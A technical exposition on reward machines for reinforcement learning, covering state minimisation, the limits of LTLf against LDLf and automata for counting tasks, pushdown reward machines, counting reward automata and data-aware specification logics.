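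One direction is immediate. If two traces leave a machine in the same state, the machine gives the same rewards from then on, so a machine with n states allows at most n classes.

For the other direction, we build a machine with one state for each class, starting in the class of the empty trace. When label σ follows trace h, the machine moves from the class of h to the class of hσ and outputs the reward for that step. This rule must not depend on which trace represents the class. If h and k are equivalent, the reward for σ is the same after both, because σ alone is a continuation. The traces hσ and kσ are also equivalent, because any continuation w of them corresponds to the continuation σw of h and k.

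No machine can have fewer states than there are classes, so this machine is as small as possible. It is also unique apart from the names of the states. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives the corresponding result that each regular language has exactly one minimal automaton.

For machines that output whole reward functions, the same argument works if the continuations are sequences of environment steps rather than labels. A Markov reward is then the case with a single class, because history does not affect the rewards along a given continuation.

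Suppose the robot receives a reward of n for its n-th delivery. After four deliveries the next one earns 5, and after seven it earns 8, so every number of deliveries needs its own class and no reward machine can express this reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give counting visits to a state as an example of something reward machines can't express. If the reward stops rising at 3, three classes are enough (no deliveries, one, and two or more). Finite memory can also count modulo a fixed number, but unlimited counting needs additions such as counters or a stack. A constant reward of 1 per delivery needs only one machine state, because the agent's return already adds up the deliveries.

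The test applies to a particular reward function, and different reward functions can rank policies identically. Suppose that at each step the robot can either deliver or wait. Delivering every time is optimal whether the n-th delivery earns a reward of n or every delivery earns a reward of 1, because waiting only postpones rewards. Yet the first reward function needs infinite memory, while the second needs none. A reward machine may therefore still express a task even if one reward function for that task fails the test.

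### Building a smallest machine

Suppose the robot must now collect a parcel and a letter from different rooms, in either order, and then go to the office without colliding. Delivering both items earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Arriving there with only one item has no effect. At most one event happens per step.

A cautious designer might begin with seven machine states: *nothing*, *parcel*, *letter*, *parcel then letter*, *letter then parcel*, *done* and *crashed*. To find the equivalence classes, the designer first groups states whose rewards match for every possible next label. The designer then splits any group whose states move to different groups on the same label, and repeats this until no group can be split.

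| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | *nothing*, *parcel*, *letter*, *done*, *crashed* / *parcel then letter*, *letter then parcel* |
| 2 | *nothing*, *done*, *crashed* / *parcel* / *letter* / *parcel then letter*, *letter then parcel* |
| 3 | *nothing* / *done*, *crashed* / *parcel* / *letter* / *parcel then letter*, *letter then parcel* |

The first round separates the state where the robot has both items, because only from there can it earn a reward on its next step. The second round separates *parcel* and *letter*, because each needs a different item to complete the load. The third separates *nothing* from the two states where the task is over, because in *nothing* the robot can still collect a first item. A fourth round separates no more states, so the smallest machine has five states.

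The reward machine does not record the order of collection, since the order never affects later rewards. It also merges *done* and *crashed* into one state, because neither leads to any further reward. A plain automaton would have to keep these two separate because it accepts one and rejects the other. The reward machine already distinguishes them by giving a reward of 1 on the transition into *done* and 0 on the transition into *crashed*.

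Thiébaux and colleagues give a small example in which the number of states depends on whether rewards are attached to states or to transitions. An agent moves between two states and earns a reward only on its first visit to the second. Their equivalent MDP attaches rewards to states, so it needs four states, including separate copies of the second state for the first visit and for later ones. If the reward is attached to the transition into the second state, three states are enough, because the two copies then have the same future.

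### What payments add to an automaton

A reward machine can give different rewards for different outcomes, whereas an automaton only accepts or rejects. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine gives a reward of 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. A machine can also reward partial progress. In a task from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026), a robot receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in the right order. Rewards can also continue indefinitely. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with a machine that has no terminal states and gives a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points. Each step also carries a small penalty for using force. Because this penalty depends on the action, the task needs a machine that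 outputs reward functions.

Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, also allow a reward of −∞ for breaking a safety rule. Like a lexicographic reward, this makes the delivery robot take the safe hall, however small the chance of collision in the corridor. But it also gives every policy with any risk of breaking the rule the same value, −∞. If the chance of collision is one in a billion in the hall and one in two in the corridor, the two routes tie, whereas a lexicographic reward would still rank the hall higher.

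*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that ordinary reward machines can't output random rewards. This matters little for ranking policies by expected return, because replacing a random reward with its mean leaves every policy's value unchanged if the reward's distribution depends only on the machine state and the label.

The individual rewards in a machine can be a poor guide to what it rewards overall. Camacho and colleagues add shaping rewards to a coffee-delivery machine that has the same structure as the robot's. With γ = 0.9, the new machine gives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before the coffee pickup, 1 for breaking one afterwards, and 2 for a successful delivery. It also gives small rewards for steps on which nothing happens. Applied to the robot, these changes raise the value of every policy by exactly 0.9. The corridor route rises from 0.9 to 1.8, and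 hitting the shelf rises from 0 to 0.9. The ordering of policies therefore stays the same, even though the machine now includes a reward for accidents.

### A common target for formal languages

No single specification language suits every task, and without a common form each language would need its own learning algorithm. So Camacho and colleagues proposed in 2019 that designers write in any language they like and translate the result into a reward machine. They list LTL on finite traces (LTLf), LTL with past operators, regular expressions, and LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. They also include parts of the agent-programming language Golog and of TLA+, a language for verifying concurrent systems. Finally, they include two fragments of ordinary LTL. In one, a finite prefix of the trace is enough to show that a formula is violated, and in the other, a finite prefix is enough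 to show that it is satisfied.

The designer supplies pairs of reward amounts and formulas, as in the 1996 work. The translation turns each formula into a finite automaton and runs all the automata side by side, so a state of the reward machine is a list with one state from each automaton. At each step, the machine outputs the sum of the amounts paired with formulas whose automata have just entered an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine outputs exactly the rewards the designer specified.

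For example, the designer's ranking of the robot's five behaviours followed from a reward of 1 for a delivery and −1 for a collision. We can attach 1 to the formula "this is the first loaded delivery, with no collision so far" and −1 to "this is the first collision". The first formula needs an automaton with four states, and the second needs one with three. Of the twelve combinations of their states, six can occur, and merging equivalent ones leaves four: *empty*, *loaded*, *delivered* and *collided*. *Delivered* stays separate from *collided* because a later collision would still give a reward of −1.

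The translation also shows that a reward machine's extra expressive power comes from the amounts and timing of its rewards. Its memory is still that of a finite automaton, and a finite set of automata with reward amounts attached can produce any rewards that a machine with numerical outputs can.

### Symbolic reward machines

The machines so far depend on a labelling function, which someone has to write for each environment. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines replace this function with guards on the transitions. Each guard is a formula about the current environment state, such as 3 ≤ x < 4 for a robot's position. The machine takes the transition whose guard is true and gives the reward attached to it. This is convenient in continuous environments, where there are infinitely many positions and a designer may not know in advance which intervals matter. Krug and Neider's learning algorithm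 can infer the intervals' bounds from observed rewards while looking for a machine with as few states as possible.

The guards add richer tests on each step but no memory. A guard depends only on the current environment state, and the machine has finitely many states. If the machine also has finitely many transitions, a designer can define one atomic proposition for each guard, true exactly when the guard is. An ordinary reward machine with the same states then gives the same rewards. Krug and Neider's proof that their learning algorithm converges uses the same pairing of environment and machine states as before.

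Richer tests don't give a reward machine more memory. A symbolic machine can reward the robot for returning to the dock with its battery charge below 20%, because that test uses only the current reading. It can't in general reward the robot for returning with less charge than on the previous visit. If the charge can be any real number, each previous reading gives a different set of later readings that earn the reward, so there are infinitely many equivalence classes unless the environment's state already includes the previous reading.

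Krug and Neider say that ordinary reward machines cannot represent even a Markov reward without suitable labels. This is true of the simple machines they consider, which output numbers, but not of machines that output reward functions.

An earlier formalism by Zhou and Li has the same name but adds memory. Its guards and rewards can depend on the entire trajectory so far, so it is not limited to finitely many classes. Krug and Neider observe that a suitable reward function of this kind makes the machine unnecessary, because the function can compute any reward from the full history.

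## Counting tasks that separate LTLf from LDLf and reward machines

Reward machines can count modulo a fixed number, but LTLf (LTL on finite traces) cannot, even though every LTLf formula translates into a finite automaton. The standard example is parity. Suppose the delivery robot carries shoes one at a time and should leave only complete pairs, so it must finish with an even number of deliveries (zero included).

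An automaton for this task needs two states. It starts in *even*, which is also its only accepting state.

| State | Next state without a delivery | Next state after a delivery | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *even* | *even* | *odd* | yes |
| *odd* | *odd* | *even* | no |

A reward of 1 on every transition into *even* turns this into a reward machine that outputs 1 whenever the number of deliveries so far is even.

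### Parity in LDLf

Regular expressions can describe the even traces, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and". De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, introduced LDLf to combine regular expressions with the convenience of a logic. The syntax below follows De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. Formulas φ and path expressions ρ have these forms:

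- φ is tt (true), ff (false), ¬φ, φ ∧ φ, φ ∨ φ, ⟨ρ⟩φ or [ρ]φ
- ρ is α, φ?, ρ + ρ, ρ ; ρ or ρ*.

Here α is a Boolean combination of atomic propositions and matches any single step where it is true. The test φ? takes up no steps but requires φ to be true at the current point. The symbol + means choice, ; means sequence, and * means zero or more repetitions.

The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches ρ, and φ is true where that stretch ends. The formula [ρ]φ is true if φ is true at the end of every such stretch. For example, ⟨true*; delivery⟩tt means that a delivery happens eventually, and [true*; collision]ff means that a collision never does. The abbreviation *end* stands for [true]ff, which is true only when no steps remain. The parity task is then

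⟨(¬delivery + (delivery; (¬delivery)*; delivery))*⟩end.

Each repetition of the outer star covers either one step without a delivery or a stretch that begins and ends with a delivery. In a four-step trace with deliveries on steps 2 and 4, the first repetition covers step 1 and the second covers steps 2 to 4. Without the delivery on step 4, no repetition can cover step 2, so the pattern cannot match the whole trace and the formula is false.

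De Giacomo and Vardi show that deciding whether any trace satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, so LDLf's extra expressive power does not move this problem into a harder complexity class. PSPACE-complete means that an algorithm can solve the problem with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that the problem is as hard as any other solvable in polynomial memory.

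### Why no LTLf formula expresses parity

LTLf has the same operators as LTL but interprets them over finite traces. ○φ is therefore false at the last step, because there is no next one. Finite traces also change the meaning of some LTL patterns. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that □◇φ ("always eventually φ") and ◇□φ ("eventually always φ") both mean only that φ is true at the last step.

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that LTL on infinite traces cannot require a proposition to be true at every second step while leaving the other steps free. The proof is a short induction that also works for parity on finite traces. Let dⁿ be the trace of n steps, each with a delivery and nothing else. By induction, a formula with m "next" operators has the same truth value on every dⁿ with n greater than m.

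- An atomic proposition depends only on the first step, which is the same in all these traces. Combining formulas with "not" and "and" preserves the claim.
- ○φ is true on dⁿ if φ is true on dⁿ⁻¹. Since φ contains one "next" fewer, the shorter trace is still long enough for the claim to apply to φ.
- φ U ψ is true on dⁿ if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true on dⁿ⁻¹. For n greater than m, the truth values of φ and ψ no longer change. If ψ is true, so is φ U ψ, and if both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value on dⁿ as on dⁿ⁻¹, and so on down to dᵐ (or it is false, if m is 0).

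A formula with m "next" operators therefore has the same truth value on m + 1 deliveries as on m + 2. One of these numbers is even and the other odd, so the formula does not express parity. The "until" operator can apply across any number of steps, but it can only detect a change, and these traces don't change until they end.

### Two families of equivalent formalisms

Other formalisms that look different from LTLf have the same limit. All entries in the same column of the table express the same sets of finite traces.

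| Kind of description | Without modular counting | With modular counting |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | LTLf | LDLf |
| Temporal logic of the past | Pure-past LTL | Pure-past LDL |
| Logic with variables for positions | First-order logic | Monadic second-order logic |
| Expressions | Star-free expressions | Regular expressions |
| Automata | Counter-free automata | All finite automata |
| Algebra | Finite aperiodic monoids | All finite monoids |

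In first-order logic over traces, variables stand for positions, and formulas can compare positions and mention the labels there. "Every request is followed by a delivery" becomes

∀x (request(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ delivery(y))).

Translating LTLf into this logic only requires writing out the definition of each operator. The converse is much harder. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that temporal logic with both past and future operators can express everything first-order logic can. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed in 1980 that the future operators are enough.

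Bojańczyk (2020), in *Languages Recognised by Finite Semigroups*, gives a first-order version of the parity argument that applies to any repeated block of steps. A formula with quantifiers nested at most k deep cannot distinguish 2ᵏ − 1 repetitions of the block from 2ᵏ. For example, a formula with quantifiers nested three deep cannot distinguish seven delivery rounds from eight, however many steps a round takes.

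Star-free expressions describe sets of traces using single steps, sequence, union and complement, but no star. The set of all traces is the complement of the empty set, and "no collision" is the complement of "anything, then a collision, then anything". Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert proved in 1971 that these expressions define the same sets of traces as first-order logic. A task written with a star is still star-free if an equivalent expression without one exists.

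An automaton has a counter if repeating some fixed block of steps takes it round a cycle of two or more states. In the parity automaton, a single delivery is such a block. Counters can also be described algebraically. Each finite trace defines a map from states to states, and joining two traces end to end composes their maps. These maps form a finite monoid, where a monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element. The monoid is aperiodic if, for every map f in it, the sequence f, f², f³, … eventually stops changing. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1965 that a regular language is star-free exactly when the monoid of its smallest automaton is aperiodic.

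Monadic second-order logic extends first-order logic with variables for sets of positions. It can express parity by stating that some set of deliveries contains the first delivery, does not contain the last, and contains exactly one of every two successive deliveries. Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot showed around 1960 that this logic has the same expressive power as finite automata, and De Giacomo and Vardi proved that LDLf does too.

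The backward-looking formulas that Bacchus and colleagues used for rewards belong to pure-past LTL, in which a formula describes the trace as seen from its last step. *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) records the known result that pure-past LTL has the same expressive power as LTLf. A pure-past formula amounts to an LTLf formula applied to the reversed trace, and reversing every sequence in a star-free set gives another star-free set, so the two logics define the same sets of traces. Pure-past formulas therefore cannot express the reward for an even number of deliveries so far. Adding up rewards from several formulas does not help, because the traces that earn a given total on their last step are a Boolean combination of star-free sets, which is itself star-free.

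De Giacomo et al. (2020) state the corresponding equivalence between pure-past LDL and LDLf in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The choice between past and future formulas can still greatly affect the size of the automaton.

### Testing an automaton for counters

*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) tests for aperiodicity by computing the monoid M of the smallest automaton and checking that every map f in M satisfies fᴺ⁻¹ = fᴺ, where N is the number of maps in M.

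For the parity automaton, a step without a delivery leaves both states unchanged, and a delivery swaps them. Any longer trace has one of these two effects, so M contains only the identity e and the swap s. With N = 2, the test requires s = s². But two swaps cancel out, so s² = e, the powers of s alternate between s and e, and the test fails.

The automaton for the robot's original task passes. Its states are ordered *empty*, *loaded*, *done*, *failed*, and no step takes it back to an earlier one. Repeating any block can therefore change the state at most three times. The same argument applies to any task that only moves forward through stages.

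The test requires the smallest automaton, because a larger one may contain a counter that does not affect which traces it accepts. For example, an automaton that accepts every trace might alternate between two accepting states at each step. *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025) states that a language is star-free if and only if its smallest deterministic automaton is counter-free.

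The monoid can be far larger than the automaton, because there are nⁿ possible maps on n states, which is 3,125 for five states and ten billion for ten. An algorithm can save memory by extending a trace one step at a time and storing only its current map, a list of n states, but it may still take a very long time. Sang Cho and Dung Huynh proved in 1991 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and *Deciding FO-rewritability of regular languages and ontology-mediated queries in Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) generalises their construction. The generalised construction turns a computation with limited memory into a minimal automaton whose language is first-order definable exactly when the computation rejects its input. These worst cases are unlikely to matter for a reward machine with only a few states.

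Another possible remedy is to extend first-order logic with counting quantifiers such as "for an even number of positions x", which express parity directly. *Deciding FO-definability of Regular Languages* (2021) shows that deciding whether an automaton's language is definable in the extended logic is also PSPACE-complete.

Even these quantifiers cannot express every regular task. Suppose a robot repeatedly swaps the contents of two neighbouring shelves out of five, and each label records only which two. A particular parcel must end on the shelf where it started. An automaton needs only five states to track the parcel, but the swaps generate all 120 rearrangements of the shelves' contents. These rearrangements form a group that is not solvable, meaning it cannot be built up in stages from counters modulo fixed numbers. *Algebraic recognizability of languages* reports a theorem of Straubing,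 Thérien and Thomas that first-order logic with modular counting expresses exactly the regular languages whose monoids contain only solvable groups. This logic therefore cannot express the shelf task, but LDLf and reward machines can. With four shelves, the group is solvable and the counting quantifiers are enough.

### Adding a proposition that flips

The impossibility proof relies on all deliveries having the same label. Suppose the designer adds a proposition *odd*, which is false at the start and flips at each delivery. The robot then finishes with an even number of deliveries if *odd* is not true at the last step:

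¬◇(odd ∧ ¬○true).

LTLf can express the task in this larger vocabulary only because the environment's state now records the parity, as it recorded the last setting in the two-lamp example.

An LTLf formula can also check that *odd* flips correctly, since this only requires comparing neighbouring steps. The set of correctly labelled traces with an even number of deliveries is therefore star-free. Erasing *odd* from those traces leaves the original parity language, which is not star-free. The same method works for any finite automaton, with one extra proposition for each state.

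Wolper considers letting formulas introduce such propositions themselves by stating that a suitable sequence of truth values exists. This restores the missing expressive power, but no fixed tower of exponentials then bounds the time needed to decide satisfiability. Wolper instead adds operators based on grammars, which keep satisfiability PSPACE-complete.

De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, move the counting into a separate clock that selects the steps on which the task formula is evaluated. If only even-numbered steps matter, the clock ticks at every second step, and the task formula does not have to track parity. They prove that if LTLf formulas define both the clock and the task, a single LTLf formula can express the combination. This can be seen in first-order logic, where the variables can be restricted to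 the ticks. A clock that ticks at every second step must therefore be defined in LDLf or by an automaton.

### Which practical tasks need modular counting

A small change in a task's wording can determine whether LTLf can express it. The table assumes that each step is one shift or one item on a conveyor, and that the labels record only the events named.

| Requirement | Can LTLf express it? |
|---|---|
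| Day and night shifts strictly alternate | Yes |
| Anna works every odd-numbered shift, and others if she likes | No |
| Inspect items 3, 6, 9 and so on, and no others | Yes |
| Inspect items 3, 6, 9 and so on, and others if convenient | No |
| Never let three items in a row pass uninspected | Yes |
| Make exactly twelve deliveries | Yes |
| Finish with a multiple of twelve deliveries | No |
| Leave the light off, when the labels record only presses of its switch | No |

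Alternation looks like counting modulo two, and De Giacomo and Vardi list "alternating sequence" among the patterns that LTLf cannot express. But they allow the two alternating conditions to be true at the same step. If both are true throughout, the pattern requires only that the trace have even length, which is the parity problem again. Day and night shifts cannot coincide, and for such cases Tesson and Thérien, in *Logic Meets Algebra*, give a star-free expression. Applied to a non-empty sequence of complete day–night pairs, it says that the sequence starts with a day shift, ends with a night shift and never has two shifts of the same kind in a row. In LTLf this is

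day ∧ ◇(night ∧ ¬○true) ∧ ¬◇(day ∧ ○day) ∧ ¬◇(night ∧ ○night).

The automaton for alternation moves back and forth between two states, with a different event for each direction. Two day shifts in a row cause permanent failure, so repeating a day shift does not act as a counter.

Inspecting exactly every third item works in the same way, because each inspection marks where the next one is due. If extra inspections are allowed, an inspection no longer marks where the next one is due. If the robot has inspected every item so far and then skips one, whether the skip is allowed depends on the item's number modulo three. Wolper's motivating example has this form, since a program must check for some condition every n steps and may also check at other times. If the goal is only to limit the gaps between inspections, a factory can use the rule about three items in a row, which LTLf can express.

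De Giacomo and Vardi cite two industrial specification languages, Intel's ForSpec and the standard PSL, as evidence that practitioners need more than LTL. Both languages add regular expressions to LTL. This is weak evidence that engineers often need modular counting, because regular expressions are also convenient for writing star-free tasks.

If episodes have a maximum length, LTLf can in principle express every regular task, because only finitely many traces are possible and a formula can list the acceptable ones. Such a formula may be very long. By the induction above, a formula needs at least 99 "next" operators to distinguish 99 consecutive deliveries from 100, whereas the parity automaton needs two states for any episode length.

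## Tasks that no finite automaton expresses

Suppose the delivery robot must deliver exactly as many parcels as it picked up and then press a "finish" button. The continuation "n deliveries, then finish" completes the task after n pickups but fails after any other number. A machine that recognizes the task therefore needs a different state for each number of pickups, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem no finite number of states is enough. So no finite automaton accepts exactly the traces that complete the task, and no reward machine rewards exactly those traces.

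Retracing a route requires memory that grows much faster than counting pickups does. If a robot must find a treasure and then return the way it came, with four possible directions for each move, there are 4ⁿ outward routes of n moves. Each has a different correct return route, so a machine must distinguish them all. The number of pickups after n steps has only n + 1 possible values.

Both arguments assume that the environment sets no limits. If the robot can hold at most five parcels and can deliver only what it holds, a machine only has to track the current load. Even without a limit on the load, a reward machine can sometimes make the right policies optimal without counting in its states, because the return reflects the count. For example, a one-state machine can give −1 for each pickup and 1 for each delivery. The undiscounted return is then 0 if the robot delivers everything it picked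 up and negative if anything is left over. This fails with discounting, because each delivery comes later than its pickup and counts for less, so the best policy is to pick up nothing.

### Fixed episode lengths

If episodes have a maximum length, an automaton, like an LTLf formula, can in effect list the acceptable traces. Every task is then regular, but the automaton may be enormous. For episodes of 20 steps, the parcel task needs about a dozen states, since a robot that picks up more than ten parcels doesn't have time to deliver them all. The return task needs at least 4¹⁰ states, or more than a million. For episodes of 40 steps, the parcel task needs roughly twice as many states as before, and the return task needs more than a trillion.

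Training runs usually have a time limit, so in practice stacks and counters mostly shorten task descriptions rather than make new tasks expressible. A designer who lengthens the episodes also needs a new finite automaton, but can keep the same machine if it has unbounded memory.

### Pushdown reward machines

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen et al., 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list that the machine can read and change only at one end, the top. Each transition depends on the machine state, the current labels and the top symbol. It leads to a new machine state, replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols (possibly empty), and outputs a reward. The machine can also make silent transitions, which read no labels, but it never has a choice between two transitions. Such machines can express the deterministic context-free languages.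 These include all regular languages and also nested patterns, such as procedure calls in a program, where the last call to start is the first to finish.

A short grammar describes the return task:

- S → P x
- P → up P down, or down P up, or left P right, or right P left, or t.

Here t stands for finding the treasure and x for reaching the starting point. Each rule for P adds a move at the front and its opposite at the back, so the way back retraces the way out.

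The corresponding machine starts in u₀ and pushes each move onto the stack. Finding the treasure takes it to u₁, where each move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. A wrong move gives a reward of −1 and ends the task in u₂. A correct move that reaches the start gives a reward of 1 and ends the task in u₃. The table traces a robot that goes up once and right twice to find the treasure, with Z marking the bottom of the stack.

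| Move | Machine state before | Machine state after | Stack after, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | u₀ | u₀ | up, Z | 0 |
| Right | u₀ | u₀ | right, up, Z | 0 |
| Right, finding the treasure | u₀ | u₁ | right, right, up, Z | 0 |
| Left | u₁ | u₁ | right, up, Z | 0 |
| Left | u₁ | u₁ | up, Z | 0 |
| Down, reaching the start | u₁ | u₃ | Z | 1 |

If the robot had gone down on its fourth move, the top symbol would have been *right*, whose opposite is *left*, so the machine would have given −1.

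The labels defined by Varricchione and colleagues record the chosen action even if a wall blocks it. A robot that walks into a wall on the way out must also take the opposite action on the way back, which may move it off its path. Strictly speaking, the machine rewards a reversed sequence of actions.

A designer who wants to check specifications by computer will want to know whether no trace satisfies a specification (emptiness), whether two specifications accept the same traces (equivalence), and whether every trace that satisfies one also satisfies the other (inclusion). Algorithms can answer all three questions for finite automata.

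For deterministic pushdown automata, emptiness remains easy to decide. Equivalence was a famous open problem until Géraud Sénizergues found an algorithm in the late 1990s. Its complexity is still far from clear, according to Jančar's *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018). The best upper bound he reports is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input, while the lower bound is only that the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Inclusion is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. *A Note on Limited Pushdown Alphabets in Stateless Deterministic Pushdown Automata* (2012) notes that this holds even for the "simple" languages, which need a stack but no separate machine states.

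No algorithm can always tell a designer whether two pushdown requirements contradict each other. Such an algorithm would also decide inclusion, which is undecidable, because one specification is included in another exactly when it contradicts the other's complement, and the complement of a deterministic context-free language is also deterministic context-free. With reward machines, the designer can check for a contradiction by running the two machines side by side and looking for a reachable pair of accepting states.

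*Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (2014) reports that an algorithm can decide whether a deterministic pushdown automaton on finite traces accepts a regular language. A designer can therefore find out whether a task needs the stack.

### How much of the stack the policy sees

The learner must now track the environment's state, the machine state and the whole stack. There are infinitely many combinations of these, but optimal values still exist because the rewards are bounded and discounted. The practical difficulty is the size of the policy. With four directions and up to 20 moves on the way out, a table would need entries for more than a trillion stacks.

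Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that use only the top k symbols of the stack. With k = 1, the maze policy distinguishes five stack cases: the four directions and an empty stack. One symbol is enough because the robot doesn't need the stack on the way out, and on the way back the top symbol determines the next move.

A top-k policy can provably match the best full-stack policy if any two situations that look the same to it have the same value and the same best actions. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a shared best action is enough. In the maze, for example, a longer remaining route has a lower discounted value, but the best move is still the opposite of the top symbol.

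Some tasks require the agent to see deeper into the stack. If the stack lists rooms to clean, a robot that sees the whole list can collect all the supplies in one trip. In the extended version of their paper, Varricchione and colleagues test this with a task in which an agent must request the right amount of soap for one to five paint stains, each represented by a symbol on the stack. They trained five agents, which could see from one to five symbols. Agents that saw more symbols earned more reward, and only the agent that saw all five was optimal.

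An agent can learn much more easily when it sees only the top symbol of the stack instead of the full stack. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in all three mazes, while the agent that saw the full stack learned it only in the smallest. Agents that also updated their estimates for other possible stacks succeeded at most in the smallest maze, because the extra updates used up the time allowed for each episode. In a harder version, the robot finds a safe place, makes several trips from there to find treasures, and then retraces its original route, which the stack keeps underneath the current one. The top-symbol agent learned this task in both the 10×10 and the 20×20 maze, and the full-stack agent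 learned it in neither.

A stack can also help a policy handle longer tasks than those it trained on. In a delivery task, Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on four deliveries per episode and tested them on eight. Agents that learned from other possible stacks and agents with a two-level policy eventually completed the longer task consistently.

### Counting reward automata

The parcel task only requires counting the parcels that have been picked up but not yet delivered. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds one or more counters to a reward machine, each holding a whole number that can't go below zero. A transition depends on the machine state, the labels and which counters are zero, and it adds a constant to each counter. For the parcel task, a single counter goes up by 1 at each pickup and down by 1 at each delivery. The machine gives a reward of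 1 if the robot finishes when the counter is zero, and a delivery at zero means failure.

In their running example, the task is to observe the letter A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A. With two As, the counter rises to 2, stays there for the B, and falls to 0 over the two Cs, after which the machine gives a reward of 1. The machine has two non-terminal states, however many As there are.

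A stack can replace a single counter. Varricchione and colleagues represent the number n as n identical symbols above a bottom marker, and test for zero by checking whether the marker is on top. A single counter can't replace a stack in general, because it can't store a route. *Unary Pushdown Automata and Straight-Line Programs* (2014) reports that with a one-symbol stack, which amounts to a counter, equivalence is decidable in polynomial time but inclusion is still undecidable.

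A second counter lets an automaton express more tasks. In an office task from Bester and colleagues, the agent collects all the mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. A stack could match the coffees to the mail, but it would be empty by the time the deliveries began. With two counters, each coffee lowers the first and raises the second, and the deliveries then lower the second. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states, one for each stage. The equivalent reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the maximum amount of mail.

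Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape, which amounts to two stacks, one on each side of the reading head. A stack of binary digits can be stored as a number, and putting a digit on the stack means doubling the number and adding 0 or 1. A machine can double a counter by emptying it into another, adding two for every one it removes. The simulation therefore takes three counters, one for each stack and one for the doubling. If their values are i, j and k, a single counter can hold all three as 2ⁱ3ʲ5ᵏ, which leaves the second counter free for the intermediate steps.

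Bester and colleagues conclude that their counting automata can model reward functions expressible in any formal language, but this claim is too strong for a usable reward. For some languages, a program can eventually confirm every member but may run forever on other traces. A counting automaton for such a language could make silent transitions forever without giving the agent its next reward. The subtitle of Bester's 2024 thesis, *Counting Reward Automata*, refers only to "decidable formal languages", for which a program can always determine whether a trace belongs to the language.

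A counter machine that expresses a task can still be impractical. For the maze, Varricchione and colleagues stored the route as a number in base 4. Each transition changes a counter only by a constant, so the number of configurations that a machine with k counters can reach in T transitions grows only like Tᵏ. Since the machine has to distinguish 4ⁿ routes of length n, some routes require exponentially many silent transitions. The counting agent trained with Q-learning solved only the 5×5 maze, and the agent that also updated its estimates for other counter values solved none. The time limit on episodes contributed to these failures, but no other encoding with a fixed number of counters would avoid the exponential growth.

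Counting automata did better than reward machines in experiments on tasks that suit counters. Bester and colleagues used a letter task in which the number of Ds must equal the number of As. One counting automaton covered every number, while the reward-machine methods needed a separate machine and policy for each. The counting method needed fewer interactions with the environment over 40 trials. These experiments fixed a maximum episode length, so a finite automaton could express the tasks. The advantage came from the counting automaton's compact description and the learning this allowed across different numbers.

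### Data and first-order logic

Other formalisms let a specification refer to data such as positions, weights and names. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build rewards from a language that can store values in variables. One of their specifications requires an agent that has moved north by a distance y to move south by y next. If y can be any whole number, the monitor needs infinitely many states.

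LTLf modulo theories replaces the atomic propositions of LTLf with first-order formulas about data. The "theory" fixes what the symbols mean, for example as arithmetic on real numbers. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, use it to specify rewards. In their warehouse example, the condition for picking up the right box is

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

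The robot must be within distance r of the box, and the box must have the right identifier and weigh less than 10.

The full logic can also compare a variable with its own value at the next step. This makes it possible to describe a program with two counters. For an instruction on line 3 that adds 1 to counter c, the formula says that at every step

line = 3 → (next(c) = c + 1 ∧ next(line) = 4).

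If the formula includes every instruction of a program, its starting values and "eventually the program halts", some trace satisfies the formula exactly when the program halts. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable, even though arithmetic with addition alone is decidable. A search can find a satisfying trace if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

Olivieri and colleagues avoid this problem by removing comparisons between steps. They replace each remaining first-order condition with an ordinary proposition and translate the resulting LTLf formula into a finite automaton. At each step, an SMT solver (a program that checks formulas over data) acts as a general-purpose labelling function by determining which conditions are true. The solver can also determine which combinations of conditions are possible, so satisfiability, equivalence and inclusion are decidable if the theory is decidable.

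Like the guards of symbolic reward machines, these conditions add no memory, so the fragment can't express the parcel task or even parity. Varricchione and colleagues make the same point about first-order reward machines, which Ardon and colleagues introduced in 2025. The transitions of these machines are labelled with first-order formulas.

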